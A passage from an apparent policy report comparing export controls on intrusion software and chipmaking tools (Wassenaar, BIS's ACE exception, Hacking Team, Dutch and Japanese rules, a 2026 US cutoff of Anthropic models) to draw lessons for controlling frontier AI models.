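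| **European Union** | 31 December 2014 | Regulation adopted 10 October 2018 |
| **United States** | Never | 7 March 2022 |

American exporters still faced some controls in the meantime. BIS believed that its encryption controls already covered most of the products, though with much easier licensing than the 2015 proposal would have imposed.

### The American exception for cybersecurity

The interim rule came with a new standing permission, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). It allows exports to most countries without an individual license, then takes the permission away according to the customer's country, the customer's ties to a government, and the intended use. Suppose an American company wants to sell a penetration-testing platform that falls under the new entries:

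| Customer | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| **Private security company in Israel** | Yes |
| **Israel's defense ministry** | No |
| **Israel's national incident response team, dealing with an attack** | Yes |
| **Bank in China** | Yes |
| **Private security consultancy in China** | No, except to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident |
| **Anyone the seller knows will break into systems without their owners' permission** | No |

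The bank qualifies because BIS gives favorable treatment to banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries. The rule on governments also covers anyone acting on a government's behalf. One commenter warned that companies would have to check a foreign researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw, which would discourage joint work. BIS accepted that some checks would be necessary but kept the rule to stop certain governments from obtaining the tools through intermediaries.

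DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of exports. BIS, by contrast, estimated that under the new entries about 1,010 shipments a year would use the exception and only 50 would need a license. Both could be right, since an exception may cover most sales and still require a lawyer to check each one. BIS put the total yearly cost at $2,520, which covers filling in 170 application forms at about half an hour each but not the time companies spend working out whether they need a form. A commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS a better estimate.

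The 2021 rule received only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The exemptions and the exception probably explain most of the drop, though the comment period was also shorter.

### Hacking Team and the European figures

Even where the entries had the same legal force, licensing depended on the officials. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold software that let police and intelligence agencies take over computers and phones. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the Italian ministry first used a catch-all control on human rights grounds, which required the company to apply for each export separately. Hacking Team used its connections with senior officials to oppose the requirement, which it warned could destroy the company.

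The EU-wide entry then took effect, and Italy's controls became looser. On 3 April 2015 the ministry gave the company a global license, which covers many sales under one permission. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists the 46 countries where the company could sell without further approval, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

In July 2015 hackers broke into Hacking Team and leaked over a million emails, exposing most of its clients. At the end of March 2016 the ministry revoked the company's license "with immediate effect," two years before it was due to expire, according to Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team’s global export license*. The company again had to ask permission for each sale outside the EU. Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*, relaying the Financial Times, reports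 that the ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in several markets. Italy was then in a dispute with Egypt over the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, in Cairo. The ministry named no country, so a link to that dispute is plausible but unproven.

The wording of the entry did not change between the two decisions, and Wassenaar's guidance offered little help with either. Bromley and Maletta note that the guidance recommends considering human rights when members export conventional weapons, but has no equivalent for dual-use items. Privacy International is a campaign group that had lobbied against the company, but the license dates and terms in its account also appear in the press reports.

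Published figures do not show whether other EU countries were stricter. According to Bromley and Maletta, member states approved or received between 7 and 25 applications for intrusion software each year from 2015 to 2022. The European Commission reports that they received 18 in 2024, out of 320 applications for all cyber-surveillance items. Across all cyber-surveillance items, they issued 293 licenses and refused 13, or about 4 percent of decisions. The Commission's report does not break down approvals and refusals by member state or type of item, so readers cannot compare Italy with Germany. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022.

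The small numbers are relevant to the American debate because European companies worked under the unamended text for almost four years without a flood of applications. The numbers could mean that authorities read the entries narrowly, as their drafters intended, that researchers kept sharing exploits without realizing they might need a license, or both.

### Lessons for an entry on AI models

#### Describing an item by what it does

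The 2013 definition described behavior that attackers and defenders share, so small changes to its wording could not have separated them. In 2017 the negotiators stopped trying to separate them through the definition and exempted certain purposes instead. An AI entry covering models that can find and exploit software flaws would have the same problem.

The reference score in the sample entry lets a developer learn from its authority whether a model is covered, but it doesn't help a defender who needs the model. Drafters should therefore write the easier licensing for defenders at the same time as the entry, and ACE's list of customers is a usable starting point.

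The existing entries may already cover some of what frontier models write. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build an unpublished exploit, the answer could be technology for developing intrusion software. The 2017 exemption protects exchanges for fixing flaws, but its drafters were thinking of people reporting to people. A short note would settle the most useful case:

> A model's answer is not "technology" for 'intrusion software' if its purpose is to help the maker or operator of the affected system fix a flaw or respond to an attack.

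A user could lie about being the operator, so providers would still need safeguards against requests that look like attacks on someone else's system.

The entries also left open how the controls apply when a company provides spyware as an online service and the customer never receives the software. Bromley and Maletta report that this seems to happen, and recommend that the EU find out how its members regulate it. The question was still open twelve years after the plenary, even though governments agree that spyware is dangerous. Drafters who postpone the question of hosted access to AI models can expect a similar delay.

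#### Consulting before the members agree

The United States consulted its industry in detail only after it had committed itself to the text. By then, the wording could change in response to comments only if every member agreed to reopen it. Publishing the draft for two months of comment in 2013 might have produced the same exemptions without two years of renegotiation.

Publishing an AI entry early could prompt developers to release weights before the control began. Governments could limit this by consulting on the definitions and exemptions while keeping the start date and score levels private. They should also consult people outside the large developers. Academics and security firms identified much of what was wrong in 2015, and a frontier laboratory has little reason to speak for a university team that tests other companies' models.

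Consultation would not need to satisfy everyone. Companies oppose most new controls, so a government that decided by the number of objections would adopt few. The useful comments in 2015 named harmless activities that the text would cover.

#### Allowing time for repairs

The members took four years to correct the text, and the United States took over four more years to put the correction into law. At the recent pace of frontier training, an AI entry with a similar mistake would be obsolete before it was corrected.

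The American delay also put EU companies at a disadvantage. The EU adopted the entries promptly, so its companies had to comply with the faulty wording until the 2018 update, while American companies never did because their government had waited. A single start date and an agreed way to suspend a faulty paragraph would remove the advantage of waiting. Because Wassenaar decides by consensus, the entry would need a suspension clause from the start. Otherwise, Russia could block the suspension.

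National guidance is the quickest stopgap. The British authority published guidance on intrusion software in August 2015, more than two years before the members changed the text, and BIS promised answers to common questions when it issued its final rule. But each authority issues its own guidance, which can add to the differences in how countries interpret the controls. At least 22 states outside the Arrangement also apply the list, and their exporters depend on their own governments for advice.

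### Where the comparison fails

Very few companies can train a frontier model, but a great many people write security tools. Bromley and Maletta found 188 companies in 31 states that make cyber-surveillance tools, including 43 that make spyware, and that count leaves out most penetration testers, researchers and students who write exploits. A government could invite every frontier developer in its country to one meeting, and could tell each of them directly that a control applies. Governments could not have contacted every affected security researcher directly in 2015.

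The difference shrinks if a capability test covers the many smaller developers that fine-tune open models. Like the researchers of 2015, some of them may not realize that they are exporters. The intrusion-software history is therefore a better guide to controls on specialized models than to controls on the largest models.

A control on frontier weights could also be more effective because there are few suppliers. A skilled person can write an exploit on a laptop in any country, while training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. A buyer refused spyware could try vendors in 17 other countries. If the few suppliers of frontier models cooperate, a refused buyer has no alternative until a comparable open-weight model appears.

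Spyware and frontier models differ even more in their customers. Bromley and Maletta describe spyware as really a single-use product, because its makers design it only for police and intelligence agencies. Licensing officers had to judge a few dozen sales a year, nearly all to governments. A frontier model's customers include ordinary businesses and private individuals, and a control that covered hosted access could affect hundreds of millions of them. Such a control would draw much stronger complaints than the security industry made in 2015.

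Consultation is easier when there are few developers, but each developer then has more influence over its own government. Hacking Team was a small company, and its warnings that it might not survive seem to have helped it get a license to export to 46 countries. A leading AI laboratory matters far more to its country's economy and armed forces, so officials would find its objections much harder to dismiss.

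## Legal and industrial reasons why states diverge

Italy licensed Hacking Team to sell spyware in 46 countries and withdrew the license a year later under the same control list entry, so the wording of an entry cannot fully explain why licensing decisions differ. National law limits what a government can control, and domestic industry affects what it wants to control. Two episodes help separate these causes: the American campaign since 2022 to get allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and the American order of June 2026 that cut allies off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

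### Legal causes

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 report by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares American export control powers with those of China and of allies in the chip industry. American law reaches furthest. Since December 2024 the United States has claimed control over foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip, including chips made on American machines. This covers almost every modern tool, and no ally has a comparable power.

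The United States can require licenses for exports to named companies. Its Entity List had roughly 3,300 entries by March 2025, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. The EU's export control law has no such list, so the EU has to use sanctions against particular companies. Japan's list covers only organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

In CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, Hideki Tomoshige describes further gaps in Japanese law. METI can ask an exporter to report a foreign buyer's resale of a Japanese machine, but it cannot punish an exporter that breaks an agreement to do so. Japan also cannot stop its citizens living abroad from working on Chinese chip projects, a power the United States has over its own citizens. Parliament would have to amend the law to change that.

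Allen and Goldston found that allies can generally restrict chips and chipmaking tools outside the multilateral regimes, so a lack of legal authority alone does not explain why they have not matched American controls. Japan, for example, wrote its 2023 controls on chipmaking tools under a law from 1949. Allen and Goldston also point to allies' willingness to act and their capacity to enforce.

American policy also shows that a government can stretch its legal powers or leave them unused, depending on how much it wants controls. Between January 2025 and November 2026, officials working under one statute controlled model weights, abandoned that control, blocked two models by letter and unblocked them. BIS then restricted remote access to chips, although Congress had not passed the bill that would have clearly authorized it.

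Constitutional protection of speech has made little difference so far. American officials left open-weight models uncontrolled for policy reasons, and China's draft promises automatic licenses for open-source releases, so the two countries have taken similar approaches despite very different constitutions. The First Amendment would matter more if a shared text required licenses for publication.

The EU has a common control list, but member states make their own licensing decisions, so authorities in the 27 states can reach different decisions about the same customer. The system also lets one state act before the others. In June 2023 the Netherlands restricted chipmaking tools under Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lets member states control items that are not on the common list for reasons of public security or human rights.

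Human-rights criteria alone have predicted little about states' export decisions. Italy gave Hacking Team its broad license even though the same ministry had earlier used a human-rights control against the company. *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* (Van der Putten, 2023) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, justified the use of Article 9 on "national security grounds." Officials can cite human-rights criteria to refuse an export, but they choose whether to do so.

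### Industrial causes

A government's interests depend heavily on its companies' position in the industry. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most other countries either supply one important part of the industry or mainly buy its products.

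No other government seems to have published a detailed position on controlling model weights, so the last column below is inferred from each country's industry and conduct.

| Country | Place in the AI industry | Relevant law | Likely aim in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Leading closed models, chip design and cloud services | Widest reach abroad; strong protection of speech | Decide who gets access, while selling widely |
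| **China** | Leading open-weight models; short of advanced chips | Broad powers, some copied from US law; outside Wassenaar | Protect its know-how without giving up open models |
| **France** | Mistral, a developer behind the frontier; buys US models | EU list, French licensing | Reliable access, and room for Mistral to grow |
| **Canada** | Cohere, which builds AI for businesses; buys US models | National list based on the regimes | Reliable access, and less dependence on US companies |
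| **Japan** | Chipmaking tools; buys US models | No control on resale abroad | Narrow entries and continued access |
| **South Korea** | Memory chips; developing its own models | Narrower powers over named companies than the US | Access now, independence later |
| **UAE** | Data centers built on US technology | Outside Wassenaar | Keep both its chip supply and its customers |
| **India** | Mainly buys AI | Wassenaar member | Access with few conditions |

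#### Exporters of models

American officials want to restrict the best models but also want the world to depend on American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts see two obstacles to exporting American AI: improvised decisions about access, and too little attention to the spread of Chinese open-source models. Those models can win customers without being the best, as long as they are useful and available.

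Chinese companies gain users abroad by publishing model weights, so a rule that required a license for every release of a strong model would hurt Chinese influence more than it would hurt American sales. China is also building its own institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai.

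#### Suppliers, hosts and buyers

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter far more to the supply of chips than of models. Washington cannot substantially slow China's technological development unless allies that make memory chips and chipmaking tools cooperate, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. These allies could ask for access to American models in return. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also argues that no credible control on frontier AI will work without these allies.

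Countries that host data centers earn money from foreign customers, which gives them a reason to check those customers lightly. They also depend on imported chips. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals and supports data centers that use American technology in the UAE and Norway. Dependence on imported chips can push a host country toward stricter oversight, as in Malaysia. In November its trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Shortly afterward, the United States published its rule on remote access, which put Malaysia among five countries that need licenses for advanced chips.

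### What leaders and companies said after the June cutoff

Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days before the G7 summit in France, so leaders responded while the loss was fresh. Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models but criticized the order as "strictly nationalist," according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. His concern was partly commercial, as he warned that nobody would buy American AI that could be switched off, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today.

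Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure, according to the French technology site Clubic. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology's potential to be "available for all countries," as reported in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that officials in Brussels accepted that serious risks justify some restrictions but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners.

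The European leaders therefore objected much more to being excluded than to the idea of a control. Their close alliances with the United States did not exempt them. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency in early June and lost it within days. Clubic reports that Washington also rejected British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for a bilateral exemption.

Two companies that compete with the American developers used the episode to argue for independence. Arthur Mensch, who heads Mistral, said the most important question for other countries was whether they controlled their own AI supply chain. Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, said that dependence on a few large American companies harmed the economic resilience and sovereignty of allied countries. Both executives sell the alternative they recommend. In an interview, *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without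 sovereign tech*, Gomez conceded that countries cannot each build their own models because models "require enormous resources." He also complained of "sovereignty washing," in which companies sell products as sovereign although they add nothing to a country's resilience.

These reactions fit the industrial explanation. France has a developer to support and promised to fund its industry, while India, which has no developer at the frontier, asked for access. However, summit speeches commit governments to little, and European governments were already moving away from American suppliers. The European Commission had announced plans to promote European AI before the summit, and in June France's domestic intelligence agency said it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, according to the German Marshall Fund. The cutoff increased support for an existing policy, and officials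 elsewhere, such as South Korea's AI policy chief, drew the same lesson from it.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The chip controls are a better test because governments had to give up sales. In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China several kinds of equipment for making advanced chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a CSIS paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson, explains that Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to join because their companies could have developed replacements and taken over the Chinese market. Dutch and Japanese companies also had more than 99 percent of the world market in 2019 for lithography scanners and steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon.

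The Wassenaar list was too narrow for what Washington wanted. It covered lithography machines that used light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers, or that could print details of 45 nanometers or less, as calculated by a set formula. This included extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines but not the next most advanced type, immersion machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometers. Both allies therefore needed national controls.

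| American step | Dutch or Japanese step |
|---|---|
| **2019:** pressure over EUV machines | **2019:** the Netherlands stops licensing EUV machines for China |
| **October 2022:** controls on tools for advanced chips; **January 2023:** reported understanding with both allies | **March 2023:** Japan announces controls on 23 kinds of equipment, in force in July; **June 2023:** the Netherlands announces its new rules |
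| **October 2023:** controls on more equipment | **September 2024:** the Netherlands adds two older immersion models |
| **December 2024:** a further round of controls | **April 2025:** the Netherlands adds measuring and inspection tools |

#### Pressure, security or industry

Every allied step in the table follows an American one, as we would expect if American pressure drove these decisions. The wording also supports this explanation. According to CEPA, Schreinemacher's letter to parliament in March 2023 copied the language of the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, almost word for word. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* describes the September 2024 controls as nearly identical to the American restrictions of the year before.

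If security concern were the main cause, one would expect the allies to have sometimes acted without being asked. But manufacturers had sold immersion machines since the mid-2000s, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government restricted them until Washington did. Reinette Klever, the Dutch minister responsible for the 2024 controls, did cite "reasons of security," and a Japanese official said that "China is not the only risk out there," according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports*. Officials may have come to share the American assessment, but public documents cannot show whether Washington persuaded or pressured them.

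Industrial interest alone would have led Japan and the Netherlands to keep selling, since China was a major customer. Both imposed controls, but industrial interest affected how they wrote them. Japan insisted that it was not aligning with the American measures, and both countries avoided naming China. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned in 2022 that Dutch cooperation with Washington would have consequences, so neutral wording may have reduced the risk of retaliation. Japan's rules directly affected only about ten companies, according to TechHQ's *Japan gets into bed with US in chip row* (2023).

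The Dutch government also had an interest in making its own licensing decisions. Before September 2024, ASML had to ask Washington for permission to export certain machines that were not under Dutch export controls. A new Dutch control then allowed it to apply to the Dutch authorities instead, SpaceWar reports. ASML's chief executive was less convinced by the security case and said that the restrictions had more to do with American economics, according to TNW's *ASML CEO* (2024).

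American pressure therefore best explains the timing, and industrial interest explains much of the scope and wording. The two causes also worked together. *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition*, a study of the Dutch case, concludes that cooperation between the government and ASML improved over time and served both economic and security interests.

Washington has less leverage over foreign AI models than over foreign chipmaking tools. Its reach over the tools depended on the American parts and technology inside them. In January 2025, BIS claimed a similar reach over models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, but it removed that provision in November 2026. A country without a leading developer also has no model exports to give up, so it would lose little by adopting a control on weights.

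#### What the trade figures show

In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi used monthly trade data from January 2021 to December 2023 to test whether the 2023 rules reduced Japanese exports. They compared exports of chipmaking tools with those of 27 similar kinds of machinery, and exports to China with those to the 42 destinations where companies could still use a standing license. They also tried to separate the effect of the American controls of October 2022.

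Exports of chipmaking tools to China rose significantly after Japan announced the controls, and again after they took effect. This does not show that controls increase trade or that officials approved every export, because Japanese trade statistics put all chipmaking tools under one code, while the rules cover 22 specific kinds of tool and one kind of inspection equipment. Sales of older tools could have hidden a fall in sales of controlled ones. The data also cover only five months after the rules took effect. Still, the study suggests that narrow controls left most of a large business intact. Japan exported $5.8 billion of chipmaking tools to China and Hong Kong in 2022, 30 percent of its worldwide sales.

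*The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) found that tighter American rules significantly reduced American exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Hayakawa and colleagues report that Dutch exports also fell but Japanese exports did not, and suggest that Japanese tools may have been outside American jurisdiction. If so, American law had more effect on an ally's exports where it applied directly than where Washington had to wait for the ally to act.

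Delay also gave buyers time to stockpile. China's imports from the Netherlands rose by 29.5 percent in October 2023 as buyers hurried to get machines before Dutch controls took full effect in January 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. That figure covers all goods, so it is only a rough measure of the rush.

Licensing practice can weaken even a strict control list. In *Tech War or Phony War?*, Fuller (2023) found American licensing of chipmaking equipment "surprisingly loose" after October 2022 and concluded that the damage to advanced Chinese chipmaking was smaller than expected. The United States was approving many exports while leading the push for its allies to restrict theirs.

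*GPS-Bench (2026)* used AI agents to simulate 13 actors affected by the 2022 chip controls, including governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories. The agents divided more by interest than by nationality, and companies on both sides wanted looser controls. But none of the 77 coalitions they formed for joint action included both American and Chinese actors. The agents were language models working from the documented record, so they may only have repeated what commentators had already written.

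### Disagreement inside the American government

A state can also diverge from its own earlier position when its departments disagree. The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, but its press release of 15 November described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented. WilmerHale also reads the phrase as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

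Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed Commerce for another delay. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Megaspeed is an Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. President Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a confrontation with China.

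These officials all worked under the same law and had access to the same government's intelligence, so their disagreement supports the view that legal authority leaves a wide range of choices open. It also means an ally matching an American control cannot know which department's view will prevail next year. In May 2026, Mariani notes, Trump confirmed that the United States was willing to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip, while Dutch and Japanese companies remained under the tool controls that Washington had asked for.

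### Differences that defeat a control

A difference between two countries' rules does harm when a buyer refused in one country can get an equivalent item through the other. This can happen only if the more lenient country has a supplier, a copy of the item or a way to pass it on. India could choose not to require licenses for exporting frontier weights without weakening anyone's controls, as long as no frontier weights were in India. If an American developer then stored a copy in an Indian data center, the lack of a license requirement could weaken other countries' controls.

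| Difference between states | Can a refused buyer exploit it? | Can drafting reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| **One refuses a license, another approves a comparable model** | Yes | Partly, by requiring consultation |
| **One lets developers publish strong models** | Yes, from anywhere | Hardly, if publishing is central to its industry |
| **Controls start on different dates** | Yes, until the last one starts | Yes, with a common date |
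| **One does not control resale abroad** | Yes, through the first buyer | Partly, through license conditions; a full solution needs new law |
| **One restricts hosted access, another does not** | Yes, if both host comparable models | Partly, with a common definition |
| **One requires licenses for foreign staff, another does not** | Rarely, if the employer protects the weights | Yes, but the gain is small |
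| **One names target countries, another covers all destinations and gives friends a standing license** | No, if both restrict the same buyers | No need |
| **They cite different legal grounds for the same control** | No | No need |

Whether a difference between national rules does harm also depends on the model. In July the German Marshall Fund reported that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A buyer refused Fable 5 could therefore find a substitute much more easily than one refused Mythos 5. Governments with limited time to negotiate should spend it on the few abilities that only their companies can supply, and accept differences elsewhere.

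### What drafting can and cannot change

Drafters can help governments with limited legal powers by justifying a control on grounds that most export laws already recognize. When the United States restricted chips in 2022, it repeatedly stressed their use in designing nuclear weapons and missiles. Allen and Benson argue that this also reminded the Dutch government that Article 4 of the EU regulation lets a member state restrict unlisted items for such uses. The Netherlands later chose Article 9 instead, but the US justification had given it another legal option. Drafters could likewise justify a control on models on the grounds of biological weapons and cyber attacks. Japanese or European officials would find it much harder to justify one on the grounds of protecting a commercial lead.

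Neutral wording can also make it easier for states to join, but China can still retaliate. Chinese restrictions on rare earths have hurt European companies too, and Mariani expects the EU to become less willing to copy American controls that arise from US-China disputes.

Better drafting could ease some of the fear of another cutoff. Members could promise each other written reasons for any cutoff and a short period of continued access for organizations that defend critical infrastructure, unless the model has been stolen or is actively harming people. The "trusted partner" status that G7 delegates discussed would have offered less because, as Clubic points out, Washington could have revoked it alone. These promises would require the United States to give up some of its freedom to act overnight, which it would not do in June, even for Britain.

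Countries with several frontier developers have different interests from countries with none, and a shared text cannot change that. Mistral and Cohere benefit when customers distrust American suppliers, Chinese companies benefit from publishing strong models, and data-center operators benefit from foreign customers. The controls on chipmaking tools suggest that governments will act against such interests when a more powerful partner insists, but will keep the control as narrow as the partner allows.
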